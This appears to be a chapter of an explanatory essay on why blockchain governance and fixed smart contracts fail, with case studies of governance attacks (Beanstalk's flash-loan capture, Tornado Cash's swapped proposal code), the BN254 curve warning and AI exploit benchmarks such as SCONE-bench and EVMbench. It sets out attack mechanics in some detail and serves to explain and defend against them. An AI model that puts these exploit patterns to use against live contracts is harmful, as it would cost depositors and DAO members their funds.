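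A stranger could not destroy a library like this today. Since an upgrade in 2024, Ethereum's self-destruct instruction deletes a contract's code only if it runs in the same transaction that created the contract. But a contract can still lock if something it depends on fails. For example, a contract that can only act on data from one fixed oracle will stop if the oracle's operator closes down, even if all the code is intact.

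### A quorum that nobody could reach

Yam Finance, a cryptocurrency project launched in August 2020, froze even though its code and its members' keys were intact. Its contract regularly adjusted the number of tokens to keep each one's price near a dollar. The day after the launch, its developers found that a line of code was missing a division, so the contract would create far too many tokens and put them in the project's reserve.

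The token holders could have repaired this mistake if they had been able to vote for a correction. But the quorum was a percentage of all tokens, including those in the reserve, which nobody could vote with. As the token supply grew, the quorum rose above the number of votes that all the other holders had together. They tried to pass a correction before the next adjustment and failed. About $750,000 in the treasury stayed locked, and the project had to start again with a new token.

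The point at which such a system freezes is easy to calculate. Let *L* be the tokens whose holders can vote, *D* the tokens that nobody can vote with, and *p* the share of all tokens that a vote needs. Even if every holder votes yes, the vote fails when

```
L < p × (L + D),    which is the same as    D > L × (1 − p) / p
```

With a quorum of 50%, the rules freeze once dead tokens, which can no longer vote, outnumber live ones. With a quorum of 4%, they freeze only when there are more than 24 dead tokens for each live one. It would take a very long time for lost keys to disable that many tokens, but a faulty line of code can do it in one transaction.

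### A permission that anyone could have given away

In May 2026, Arbitrum came close to the same kind of deadlock through a different fault. Arbitrum is a network that processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and records the results there. Its token holders vote on rule changes. When a major change passes, a "bridge" sends the decision to a contract on Ethereum that enforces a timelock, a compulsory wait before the change takes effect. That contract accepts major changes only from the bridge, which has a permission called the proposer role.

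The timelock contract also had a standard function that lets the holder of a role give it up, which is useful when a person steps down. The function checked that the caller was the bridge, but the bridge passes on messages from anyone. Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains that any user could therefore have sent a message that made the bridge renounce its role. The token holders could still have voted, but the timelock contract would have rejected every major change they approved, including one to give the role back.

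Nobody exploited the flaw, and the foundation stresses that no funds were at risk. The deadlock would not have been permanent, because Arbitrum's security council, a small named group that can make emergency changes without a full vote, could have restored the role. The council would also have had time to block the attack, because messages from Arbitrum to Ethereum wait seven days. It heard of the flaw at 00:24 on 22 May and completed its repair at 18:50 on 24 May, about 66 hours later. The repair made the bridge refuse that one message and left the faulty function for a later upgrade to correct.

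Both Parity and Arbitrum had a function that was harmless when the expected caller used it, but a stranger could reach it by another route. The outcomes differed because Arbitrum's council could act without the broken part, while the owners of the Parity wallets had to ask the whole of Ethereum for a fix.

### When the rules can no longer change themselves

These deadlocks happen when a change needs *q* votes and fewer than *q* voters can ever act. The rules are then frozen, including the rule for changing them. Lowering *q* or adding voters would solve the problem, but lowering *q* also needs *q* votes, and adding voters usually needs a vote too. The only way out is a power that doesn't depend on the vote, such as Arbitrum's council, and someone has to create it before the deadlock.

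A blockchain doesn't show whether silent voters have chosen to sit out a vote or have lost their keys and can never vote again. In December 2026, an Arbitrum vote on releasing funds frozen after a theft from the exchange Binance had 160.6 million tokens in favour, against a quorum of 150 million, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). If the holders of 7% of those tokens had stayed silent, the vote would have fallen short. The holders could have tried again, but nobody could have told from the chain how many of the silent ones still had their keys.

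The freeze can also be partial. For example, the agents' treasury might lose two of the keys held by humans but still make small payments. If changing the rules takes more votes than making a payment, the members may not discover for years that they can never change the rules again.

A lost component, a lost key and an unreachable quorum can all cause a freeze, but they need different precautions:

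| Cause | What still works | What would restore control | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost component | Every key, and perhaps the vote itself | Power to replace the component or grant its permission again | Parity's library; the Arbitrum bridge's role, had someone renounced it |
| Lost key | The code and the other members' keys | Power to replace a member | A treasury whose member list is fixed |
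| Unreachable quorum | The code and, in some cases, every key | Power to change the quorum, or which votes count towards it, without a vote | Yam Finance |

Spare signers help only against lost keys, not against the loss of a component, which comes with no gradual warning. Keys tend to disappear one at a time, so members who regularly prove that they can still sign can notice when few spares remain and replace someone while they still have enough votes.

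*EIP-XXXX* suggests a possible way to handle a quorum that can't be reached. Its main route for restoring the library requires consent from wallet owners with at least half of the frozen ether. Because some owners have surely lost their keys since 2017, the draft adds a second route, under which owners with 30% of the ether must respond and 83% of the responses, by value, must be in favour. This keeps missing owners from blocking a decision, but it also lets owners with about a quarter of the ether decide for everyone. In a treasury where anyone can buy votes, a threshold that low would make it cheaper to take the money.

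## How do attackers take control while obeying the voting rules?

Yam Finance froze because its token holders could not reach the quorum. But if a quorum is easy to reach, an outsider can reach it too. In a governance attack, someone takes control of a system by gaining enough votes under its own rules. The contract then carries out the decision, even if it gives one person the whole treasury.

### From proposal to execution

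Like The DAO, most later DAOs give one vote to each token, and anyone can buy and sell the tokens. Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on DAOs from ETH Zurich, describe the usual sequence:

1. Someone who holds enough tokens submits a proposal, which includes the code or transaction to run if it passes.
2. After a delay, the contract takes a snapshot, a record of how many votes each account has. Tokens bought later don't count.
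3. Voting stays open for several days.
4. The proposal passes if a majority votes in favour and the turnout reaches the quorum.
5. The contract executes the proposal, in many DAOs after a timelock.

Many DAOs also require holders to delegate their votes, to themselves or someone else, before the snapshot, or their tokens don't count in that vote. Most holders never do. Across 26 DAOs, Feichtinger and colleagues found that on average only 5% of all tokens took part in the five most recent votes. *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (Dotan, Yaish and colleagues, 2023) reports similar averages at three large financial projects: 3.7% at Aave, 6.4% at Uniswap and 11.2% at Compound. Each vote is a transaction with a fee, and fewer people voted when fees were high, so an attacker can also wait for a day when fees are high.

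### When an attack pays

An attack pays when the votes cost less than what they control. As a formula:

```
n × p × d + f < V

n = votes needed to win
p = price of one token
d = share of the price lost by the time the attacker sells
f = fees, interest and bribes
V = value the vote controls, apart from the DAO's own tokens
```

*V* leaves out the DAO's own tokens because their price tends to collapse in an attack.

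Neodyme's *How to Hack a DAO* describes an invented DAO with a treasury of $100 million and a billion tokens priced at one cent each. The DAO holds 800 million tokens and doesn't vote with them, so just over 100 million would beat any opposition, at a cost of about $1 million. Since few holders vote, 60 million tokens, or $600,000, would probably be enough. The attacker could lose the whole purchase price (*d* = 1) and still make about $99 million. A majority in a DAO can take everything, whereas a person who buys 51% of a company still owes the other shareholders their part of its assets.

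The real price would rise as the attacker bought. Feichtinger and colleagues checked how many tokens were for sale on the exchange Uniswap in March 2024. An attacker could have bought enough there to exceed the average turnout at two DAOs, but not enough to exceed all the delegated votes at any DAO they checked. These figures understate the danger because they leave out conventional exchanges. At one DAO, Ampleforth, the treasury was worth about five times as much as all the delegated votes, even without counting the DAO's own tokens.

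Existing voters may also be tempted to take the treasury. If it is worth more than half of all delegated tokens, voters with a bare majority of those tokens could split it and profit even if the tokens became worthless. Gitcoin, a DAO that funds open-source software, was close to that point at 41%. Feichtinger and colleagues know of no majority that has done this.

The fixed member list protects the agents' treasury from this kind of takeover. If agents could join freely, an attacker could register many of them, which would have the same effect as buying tokens.

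### Getting the votes

The simplest method is to buy voting tokens. In February 2022 an attacker who held tokens in Build Finance proposed taking control of the creation of new tokens. Members raised the alarm in a chat channel and voted the proposal down. The next day the attacker moved the tokens to another account and tried again, and nobody noticed. The attacker then created new tokens, exchanged them for other people's money and left with about $470,000.

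People who buy voting tokens can do harm without stealing anything. In March 2022 an account acquired Aave tokens and proposed that Aave accept the currency TerraUSD as security for loans. It cast 230,900 of the 487,700 votes in favour, then disposed of the tokens. TerraUSD collapsed two months later. Dotan and colleagues traced some of the account's funds to an address associated with the company behind TerraUSD.

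Borrowing voting tokens is cheaper than buying them, because the attacker returns the tokens and doesn't lose money if their price falls. An ordinary cryptocurrency loan requires collateral. A flash loan requires none, but the borrower must repay it within the same transaction. If the repayment fails, the whole transaction fails and the lender keeps the money. Anyone who can pay the fee can therefore control a very large sum for the length of one transaction.

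An attacker can also bribe voters. Delegates are tempting targets because they often control far more votes than their own tokens give them. They therefore lose little if the token's price collapses, although they risk their reputations and possibly prosecution. Small holders may sell their votes cheaply because their votes rarely change the result. Some services rent out votes openly. Researchers have built prototypes of "Dark DAOs", which would buy votes in secret so that other members could not react, but Feichtinger and colleagues knew of none in use.

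A large holder who has never voted can also take control by starting to vote. In March 2024, six of the DAOs in the survey had at least one account with more tokens than all the delegated tokens combined. In October 2022, the exchange Binance moved some of its customers' Uniswap tokens between its own wallets and became one of Uniswap's largest delegates, with 13 million votes. Binance called this an accident and didn't use the votes.

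Finally, an attacker can disguise a proposal or hide it among others. At Synthetify, a project on the blockchain Solana, someone bought enough tokens to outvote the three largest holders and submitted more than 20 pointless proposals over two months. Nobody else voted on any of them. In October 2023 the attacker submitted one that took the project's funds, about $230,000, and it passed unopposed. Blockworks (2023) quotes Solana's co-founder Anatoly Yakovenko as saying that "any DAO with pure token voting is just waiting to be attacked". He wanted DAOs to pay councils to stay alert and to give them a veto.

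### Beanstalk: a billion dollars for one transaction

Beanstalk was an Ethereum project that issued Beans, a currency meant to stay at one dollar. Users who deposited Beans and certain related tokens received votes in return. Ordinary proposals had to wait until voting closed, but the contract also had an emergency function. gmhacker.eth, in *Hack Analysis*, reproduces the code, which in simplified form was:

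```
function emergencyCommit(proposal)
    require proposal is at least 24 hours old
    require voting on proposal is still open
    require share of votes in favour, as of now, >= 2/3
    run the proposal's code
```

The attack took two days, and all but the first step happened in a single transaction.

1. On 16 April 2022 the attacker deposited enough Beans to be allowed to make proposals and submitted two. One would give $250,000 to Ukraine. The other would hand Beanstalk's deposits to the attacker, but it referred to an address that held no code yet, so nobody could read what it would do.
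2. The next day, once 24 hours had passed, the attacker took out flash loans of $1 billion in three dollar-linked currencies from Aave, and about $44 million in two others elsewhere.
3. The attacker exchanged the money for tokens that Beanstalk accepted and deposited them. The deposits carried votes immediately, which gave the attacker more than 78% of the total.
4. The attacker called `emergencyCommit`. Every check passed, and the proposal's code transferred the deposits to the attacker.
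5. The attacker converted the deposits back into the borrowed currencies, repaid the loans, sent $250,000 to Ukraine after all and kept 24,830 ether, worth about $76 million.

CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* puts the fee on the billion dollars from Aave at about $900,000 and the total damage at about $182 million. The attacker's profit was much smaller, partly because many of the stolen deposits were in Beans, which lost most of their value. *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), a statement by the developers, Beanstalk Farms, counts about $77 million in assets other than Beans and says the team destroyed the Beans left in the attacker's contract.

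The attack worked because Beanstalk counted votes using deposits as they stood when someone called the function. If it had counted only deposits made before the proposal existed, the borrowed money would have carried no votes and the attack would have failed.

Stricter versions of the other rules would have done much less to stop the attack. A longer wait would have given members more time to become suspicious, but the attacker needed the loan only at the end. A higher threshold would have required a larger loan. If the other members have *S* votes and none of them supports the proposal, an attacker needs *S* × *t* / (1 − *t*) new votes to reach a share of *t*. That is 2*S* for a threshold of two-thirds and 3*S* for 75%. The attacker had about 3.5*S*, enough for either. A threshold of 90% would have required 9*S*, and therefore a loan about two and a half times as large. A loan that size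 might have been hard to get, but honest members could hardly have reached 90% in an emergency.

gmhacker.eth blames the lack of a delay between voting and execution. A delay helps, but Neodyme points out that it isn't enough if voters can withdraw their tokens as soon as voting ends. An attacker could then repay the loan immediately, cover the fee out of their own pocket and collect the treasury when the delay was over.

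In *Flash loan governance vulnerability* (Stephens), the head of an auditing firm describes such takeovers as new and largely undocumented when Beanstalk launched. But researchers had warned MakerDAO, a large lending project, about the danger in February 2020. That October, another project used a flash loan to hurry its own proposal through a MakerDAO vote. After the theft, Beanstalk's developers shut off the voting system, and a multisig replaced it.

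### Indexed Finance: a threat to lock the money for ever

Indexed Finance, the trading protocol behind the Ontario lawsuit mentioned earlier, was almost abandoned by November 2023. Its contracts still held about $90,000, according to Blockworks' *Blackmail thwarts $90K ‘hostile governance attack’ on DAO*. The 400,000 tokens needed for a quorum cost about $4,000, so the protocol was an obvious target under the capture condition above.

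On 16 November someone bought tokens and made a proposal, with no title or description, to take over the treasury. A person watching the DAO noticed it and demanded 40% of the proceeds to keep quiet. The attacker seems to have refused, so the blackmailer told Laurence Day, a former contributor, who appealed on social media for votes against it. The proposal failed by about $90 worth of tokens. The attacker had sold their tokens before voting ended, so anyone could have cancelled the proposal, but nobody did.

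The defenders expected a copycat and had no reliable way to outvote one. They proposed transferring control of the treasury to a contract that nobody controlled, which would put the money permanently out of reach. In the terms used earlier, they were preparing to cause a liveness failure to prevent a safety failure.

On 22 November another attacker, with more tokens, submitted a proposal, and this time there were too few votes against it to block it. But the defenders' proposal was a day older and would execute first. The attacker had bought the tokens after voting on the defenders' proposal began, so the snapshot excluded those tokens from that vote.

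Neither side wanted the money destroyed, so they bargained through messages attached to Ethereum transactions. According to The Block's *Indexed DAO to distribute remaining treasury after defeating hijack attempts*, the attacker asked for half. Dillon Kellar, one of the founders, offered $10,000 and threatened to burn the whole treasury if the attacker refused. The attacker asked for $17,000, then accepted the original offer with four hours left and withdrew the proposal. The DAO gave control to a multisig of former contributors, who planned to repay victims of the 2021 theft.

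The threat worked because the defenders would lose the money anyway if they did nothing, while the attacker could still gain something. Such a threat would be a poor defence for a treasury that people needed to keep using.

### Tornado Cash: a proposal that changed after the vote

Tornado Cash is a service on Ethereum that mixes users' money to hide where it came from. Holders of its token, TORN, govern it by locking their tokens in a contract and voting. In May 2023 an attacker submitted a proposal, claiming that it used the same logic as one the holders had approved earlier. The new proposal also contained a self-destruct function. The holders approved it on 20 May.

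The attacker then replaced the proposal's code without changing its address. Composable Security explains that this relied on the two ways Ethereum can calculate a new contract's address. The first uses the creator's address, a number the creator chooses and the new contract's code. The second uses only the creator's address and a count of the contracts it has created, so the new contract's code doesn't affect the address.

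1. The attacker used the first method to create a contract, here called the factory. The same inputs would always produce the same address.
2. The factory used the second method to create the harmless-looking proposal.
3. After the vote, the attacker destroyed both contracts, which also erased the factory's counter.
4. The attacker created the factory again at its old address. Because its counter had returned to the start, the next contract it created landed at the proposal's old address, with different code.

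The token holders had approved an address, and the governance contract ran whatever code was stored there. The new code changed the voting records so that accounts that had locked no tokens appeared to have locked 10,000 each. This gave the attacker 1.2 million false votes, more than the roughly 700,000 genuine ones.

These votes gave the attacker every power that the token holders had. According to The Block's *Attacker uses malicious proposal to take over Tornado Cash governance* (2023), the attacker could take all the locked TORN and disable the router, a contract through which the service operated. Token holders had no power over the ether that users had deposited for mixing, so the attacker could not take it, except from one pool on another blockchain, Gnosis Chain, whose code was upgradeable.

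The attacker took 483,000 TORN and exchanged most of it for 485 ether, worth about $890,000, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that the attacker laundered 572 ether through Tornado Cash itself. The attacker then unexpectedly proposed to give control back, and the proposal passed on 26 May with 517,000 votes in favour and none against. The genuine holders could not have forced it through, because the attacker had more votes than all of them together.

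Since 2024, Ethereum has let a contract delete itself only during the transaction that created it. This closed this route, because a proposal has to outlast that transaction. But an approved proposal can still call a second contract that the proposal's author can upgrade.

### Polymarket: capturing the court of appeal

An attacker can also capture the body that decides the hardest cases under an escalation rule. Polymarket is a website where people bet on events, and its contracts get the results from an oracle called UMA. Someone proposes an answer and puts up a bond, and the answer stands if nobody disputes it in time. If someone disputes it, people who have staked UMA's token vote on the answer.

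In March 2025, Polymarket users had bet $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with President Trump. The market resolved to "yes" although the two countries had not reached an agreement. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*, others challenged the result, but a large holder of UMA tokens cast a substantial number of votes for "yes" and the result stood. Polymarket acknowledged that the outcome went against its users' expectations but gave no refunds.

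In the capture condition, *V* is usually a DAO's own treasury. Here it was the money in other people's bets on Polymarket, and nothing tied the price of UMA's tokens to that amount. A voter who had also placed bets could have won more from a false answer than they lost on their tokens.

UMA responded by changing who may propose an answer. *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025) proposed a new version of the oracle for Polymarket, and token holders approved it on 6 August, according to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*. Polymarket can now restrict proposals in a given market to a whitelist of people with an accurate record. Risk Labs, a company that works on UMA, manages the default list at its own discretion (UMA, *Default Proposer Whitelist*). UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) counts 177 addresses on the list in November and reports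 that incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in a first-month comparison.

With the whitelist, fewer cases reach a vote, but the same token holders still decide disputed ones. UMA presents this as a virtue, promising in *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) to preserve "open, decentralized dispute resolution". A critic cited in Polymarket Guide objected that the problem was how UMA verified proposals rather than who made them. The critic was right about the Ukraine market, where the result stood because of the vote. A large holder could sway a vote in the same way today.

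### What auditors look for

Feichtinger and colleagues sorted 28 incidents up to early 2024 into four categories. Eight incidents combined several methods, so the category counts add up to more than 28.

| Category | What the attacker does | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Bribery | Pays for votes without acquiring the tokens | 4 |
| Token control | Buys, borrows or already holds enough tokens | 14 |
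| Human–computer interaction | Misleads or distracts the voters | 9 |
| Code and protocol | Exploits a bug in the voting contract or a connected one | 9 |

Almost all the critical flaws that auditors reported were in the last category. Auditors are good at finding these. In May 2023, one discovered that certain proposals in the voting software Agora could pass with more votes against than in favour. But an auditor who only checks whether the code follows its rules may approve a contract that anyone with $4,000 can take over. Reading the contract also doesn't reveal faults in voting websites. For almost four months in 2021, the voting website Tally had a bug that caused it to record votes against a proposal as votes in favour.

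The survey found few audits with critical findings, and its incidents came from news, social media and conversations with experts, so the table doesn't measure how common each attack is. Even so, it is a reason not to treat a clean audit as proof that a voting system is safe. Beanstalk had also been audited. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that the auditor said the code that failed differed from the code it had examined, and that the developers disputed this.

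### Snapshots, holding periods and time-weighted votes

A snapshot stops flash-loan attacks because the borrower has to return the tokens within one transaction and so holds none when the contract records the balances. It doesn't stop people who buy tokens or borrow them for longer. They can even sell right after the snapshot and still vote, which keeps *d* small. Some DAOs reduce this risk by letting anyone cancel a proposal if its author's holdings fall too low, but this works only if somebody notices, as Indexed Finance found.

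Snapshots can also keep defenders from voting. An attacker chooses when to make a proposal and can prepare the votes beforehand. Several DAOs in the ETH Zurich survey took the snapshot one block after the proposal, which on Ethereum means seconds later. Members who had not delegated their tokens by then could not use them to vote on it. A delay of a few days would let them delegate, but it would also give the attacker time to buy more tokens.

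With a holding period, tokens carry no votes until their owner has kept them for a set time. An attacker then has to pay interest or risk a fall in the price for longer. Wango, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Security and Liquidity*, point out that this makes tokens less convenient for honest members too. A holding period also protects only the voting system. In April 2025 a thief took about $70 million from the payment project UPCX, which had a seven-day holding period for governance proposals. The thief did not need to win a vote because they had gained control of an administrator's wallet that could replace the contract's code.

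Time-weighted voting gives more votes to people who commit their tokens for longer. At the exchange Curve, members lock their tokens for up to four years, and their votes shrink as the end of the lock approaches. A member who locks 100 tokens for four years starts with four times as many votes as one who locks 100 for a year. Wango and colleagues found no successful flash-loan attack on Curve's voting system. However, newcomers have little say under time-weighted voting, and early members can become entrenched.

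A lock makes it costly to loot a treasury and leave, because the attacker still owns the tokens when their price collapses. It is less effective against someone who stays and takes a little at a time. Balancer, another exchange, used locked votes to decide which trading pools received new tokens. A user called Humpy gained 35% of the votes, set up a pool and directed $1.8 million in new tokens to it, while the pool earned Balancer $17,000. When the other members changed the rules, Humpy moved to a different pool and continued. Dotan and colleagues report that the dispute ended in a "peace treaty" that gave Humpy control of 17.5% of all future Balancer tokens.

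## Do fixed contracts become less safe as they age?

A contract with no vote and no administrator avoids governance attacks, but it can still become less safe as it ages. Although fixed code can't acquire new bugs, an assumption it depends on can fail, or attackers can get better at finding mistakes that were there from the start. Cryptocurrency users often regard a contract that has held money for years without a theft as proven. That record is some evidence of safety, because the money rewards anyone who can break the code, but it only shows that the contract has withstood attackers so far.

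### What Tornado Cash trusts a curve to do

The first kind of ageing affected Tornado Cash, a mixing service, in December 2026. The attacker who took over its voting system in 2023 had no power over the Ethereum pools that hold users' ether. Each of the four main pools accepts deposits of one fixed size, the largest being 100 ether.

1. The depositor's software picks two secret numbers, scrambles them into a code from which nobody can recover them, and sends the code to the pool with the ether. The pool adds the code to a public list. The depositor keeps the secret numbers, called the note.
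2. To withdraw, the user produces a zero-knowledge proof. It shows that the user knows the numbers behind one of the codes on the list, without revealing which one.
3. The pool checks the proof and pays a fresh address that has no visible link to the deposit.

Simplified, the withdrawal function for the largest pool looks like this:

```
function withdraw(proof, tag, recipient)
    require tag has not been used    // one tag per deposit
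    require proof is valid           // relies on BN254
    mark tag as used
    pay 100 ether to recipient
```

BN254 is an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding them together. A computer can quickly add an agreed point *G* to itself *k* times to get *kG*, but working backwards from *kG* to *k* should take impossibly long. People can therefore publish *kG* and keep *k* secret. BN254 also has a "pairing", an operation *e* that can check a multiplication without revealing the numbers. If *H* is a second agreed point, anyone who has *aG*, *bH* and *cG* can confirm that *a* × *b* = *c* by testing whether

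```
e(aG, bH) = e(cG, H)
```

The pool accepts a proof if an equation of this kind holds. The equation uses points that more than a thousand volunteers generated together in 2020. The volunteers published the points and were supposed to delete the secret numbers behind them. Anyone who had those numbers could write valid proofs for deposits that never existed. Anyone who could get from *kG* back to *k* could calculate the secret numbers from the published points.

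### The warning of 6 December 2026

On 6 December 2026, two Ethereum Foundation researchers, Justin Drake and Antonio Sanso, published *A security warning about the BN254 curve* on the foundation's blog. The post says that "BN254 should now be treated as insecure, including against classical, non-quantum attackers," as quoted in CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit* (2026). The researchers said that Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets needed no action. Besides Tornado Cash, they named two privacy tools that rely on the curve, Railgun and Privacy Pools, and they asked developers of other applications that use BN254 proofs to review their defences.

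White, who runs the site Web3 Is Going Just Great, pointed out that the researchers did not explain the weakness or what an attack would cost. But Drake said on Twitter that there was a "material chance" someone could drain Tornado Cash with one forged proof, for far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars it held. Each valid proof releases only one fixed sum, so a thief would probably need many withdrawals, but once someone had recovered the secret numbers, each further proof would cost almost nothing.

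Nobody can repair the pools. Until May 2020 the developers could replace the contract that checks the proofs, but they gave up that power by transferring it to an address nobody controls. The function is still in the code, but no one can call it. CoinLab notes that some other applications that use BN254 can upgrade through a vote.

Users could therefore protect their deposits only by withdrawing them. The foundation advised them to do so over the coming weeks without panicking, to send each deposit to a fresh address they controlled, and never to share their notes. According to CoinLab, the foundation also warned about fake recovery services, since anyone who obtains a note can take the deposit. If a thief forges withdrawals, the last users to withdraw will bear the loss, because a pool pays out on each proof it accepts as valid, in order of arrival, until it is empty.

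White's figures for the money at stake differ from those that CoinLab relays from The Block:

| Service | White | The Block, via CoinLab |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado Cash | $491 million | $444 million (306,483 ether in four pools) |
| Railgun | $87 million | $100 million |
| Privacy Pools | $9 million | not given |

The price of ether or deposits outside the four pools may explain part of the gap for Tornado Cash. About 5,150 ether, less than 2% of the total, left in the first three hours.

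### How likely an attack is

Cryptographers measure a curve's strength in bits. At 128 bits, the best known attack takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps. Many software libraries adopted BN254 as a 128-bit curve, but *Pairing-Friendly Curves* (2025), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, puts it at no more than 100 bits because of a later attack. Zellic's audit note *BN254 security level* estimates about 102. Researchers had published that attack by 2016, three years before Tornado Cash launched. Tornado Cash's developers had little choice but to use BN254, because it was the only pairing curve that contracts could use cheaply on Ethereum.

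An attack of 2<sup>100</sup> steps is still far out of reach. If a rented processor costs $2 an hour and performs ten billion steps a second, the attack would cost about $70 quadrillion. For $100 million, an attacker could buy about 2<sup>71</sup> steps, so Drake's estimate implies a method about 700 million times cheaper than the published ones. The best reason to doubt that a practical attack exists is that outsiders can't check whether anyone has found such a method.

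CoinLab found no report of an attack, but this is weak evidence of safety. A forged withdrawal looks the same as a genuine one, because the proof hides which deposit it belongs to. A patient thief could blend in with users withdrawing on the foundation's advice, and the shortfall would show only when the pool ran out. The advice was sound even if the danger is small. A 5% chance of losing $444 million is an expected loss of $22 million, while each user who withdraws pays a fee and may lose some privacy.

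AI may have played a part in the warning, but the public evidence is circumstantial. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI reporting that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. The companies named no algorithm, withheld their methods, and saw no immediate threat to the public.

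Three US agencies had made a similar assessment on 2 December. The same day, one of them, the National Security Agency, separately called the discoveries "a significant threat", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices. The Rupture Brief also reports that the companies did not say whether their findings affected elliptic curves.

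Vitalik Buterin connected recent events with elliptic curves, but he based this on what he called whisper networks, which nobody has verified. Halvorsen (2026), in *Buterin*, also reports that nine Bitcoin developers said on 3 December, three days before the BN254 warning, that they knew of no concrete attack and had no private information.

Choosing a stronger curve at the start might only have delayed the problem. According to Zellic, the cryptocurrency Zcash moved from BN254 to a curve called BLS12-381 because of the earlier attack. Ethereum's validators, the computers that now confirm its blocks, also sign with BLS12-381. On 6 December Buterin described that curve as "maybe within nation-state reach" and said Ethereum's developers had reworked their plans to favour cryptography based on hashes, the one-way scrambling that Tornado Cash also uses for its list of deposits. Ethereum can make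 that change with a hard fork, but a contract that carries its own fixed proof checker can't switch to the new cryptography.

The agents' treasury contains no cryptography of its own, because Ethereum checks its members' signatures. But those signatures also depend on an elliptic curve, and the member list is fixed. If that curve were broken, a thief could sign as any agent. Ethereum could introduce a safer kind of signature, but it would also have to let existing addresses switch to it and disable their old keys. Otherwise the agents would need new addresses, which the treasury has no way to admit.

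### Old mistakes that attackers found late

An ageing contract can also become less safe without any change in mathematics. In January 2026 a thief took about $26.2 million in ether from a contract that the computing project Truebit had deployed in 2021. The contract sold Truebit's token at a price it calculated from the order size, and also bought tokens back.

The flaw was an integer overflow. A computer stores a number in a fixed amount of space, and a sum that is too large wraps round and continues from zero. If the largest number a program can store is 255, then 200 + 100 gives 44. Solidity has stopped such calculations automatically since version 0.8, released in December 2020, but Truebit had used an older version. The thief ordered so many tokens that the calculated price wrapped round to almost nothing, then sold the tokens back to the contract for ether.

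The bug had been there for about five years, and any programmer who knew the older versions of Solidity could have recognised it, so the theft doesn't show that AI found the bug.

An attacker took about $128 million from the exchange Balancer in November 2025. The affected pools ran code that had launched in 2021 and that several firms had audited. The code rounded some amounts slightly in the wrong direction. The attacker reduced the pools' balances until the rounding error was large compared with what remained, then repeated small trades to multiply it. Balancer could no longer pause many of the older pools because its power to do so had expired, a limit the designers had intended to make the pools more trustworthy.

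Some observers suspected that a language model helped write the Balancer attack, because the attacker's contract contained leftover debugging messages. Human programmers leave such messages too, so this is an industry guess.

### What AI agents can do in tests

The demonstrated evidence comes from simulations. In December 2025 Anthropic published SCONE-bench, a collection of 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. For each contract, an agent gets a private copy of the blockchain as it stood just before the real theft and has an hour to take the money. Between them, ten models stole from 207 of the contracts (51%), in simulated thefts worth $550 million.

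The models' training data might have included accounts of the older thefts, so the researchers also tested models on 34 contracts that attackers had exploited after March 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of them, for up to $4.6 million.

Every contract in the collection had a flaw that someone had already exploited. To see whether agents could find unknown flaws, the researchers ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known problems. Both agents found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in simulation. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, so it barely broke even. These contracts were new, so the experiment doesn't measure how many flaws remain in old ones, but it does show that a search costs about $1.22 per contract.

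That price changes what a long clean record is worth. Searching a contract for flaws pays when

```
p × V > c

p = chance that the search finds a usable flaw
V = money the contract holds
c = cost of the search
```

In Anthropic's experiment, *p* was 2 in 2,849. If an expert charges $20,000 to study a contract and has the same chance of success, the search is profitable only when the contract holds more than about $28 million. For the agent, the threshold is about $1,740. An expert would succeed more often than *p* suggests, but the gap is so wide that the agent's threshold would still be far lower. A contract that has held $1 million for five years may never have been studied seriously, but it is now likely to be.

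OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm published a second benchmark, EVMbench, in February 2026. It tests how well agents can find, repair and exploit about 120 serious flaws from 40 audits. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded on 72% of the exploit tasks, compared with 32% for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Agents did worse at finding flaws, with the best one detecting 46%.

OpenZeppelin, the security firm that analysed the Parity freeze, checked the benchmark and objected that some of its supposedly serious flaws were not valid, and that models could have seen the audits in training. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) tested agents on 22 real incidents that happened after the models' release. The agents detected up to 65% of the flaws but completed no thefts in 110 attempts. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 19 out of 34. The two studies used different incidents and gave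 their agents different tools, which may explain some of the gap. Newer models have since overtaken those tested in both studies, so the scores are a poor guide to what an attacker could do in December 2026.

### Contracts that have held, and proofs in advance

Some fixed contracts have aged well. A short contract that exchanges ether for an equivalent token has worked since December 2017. The deposit contract that validators use to lock up their ether has received tens of millions of ether since 2020. It has no function for paying anything out, so a thief has much less opportunity to steal from it than from a pool or a treasury.

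The deposit contract was also checked unusually thoroughly before it opened. *End-to-End Formal Verification of Ethereum 2.0 Deposit Smart Contract* (Park, Zhang and Rosu, 2020) describes a proof that the contract's compiled code matched a mathematical description of what it should do. A formal proof covers every possible input, not just the ones tried in testing. The work exposed serious bugs, including some in the compiler, the program that translated the contract into the code Ethereum runs. The compiler bugs could not have been found by reading the contract's source code alone.

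Developers can also use AI to protect a contract, by running the same agents an attacker would while the code can still be corrected. This costs only a few dollars per contract, so they have little excuse not to do it. But once the code is permanent, an attacker can try again with every new model, including those that weren't available to the developer before deployment. An audit that found nothing therefore gives less assurance as models improve.

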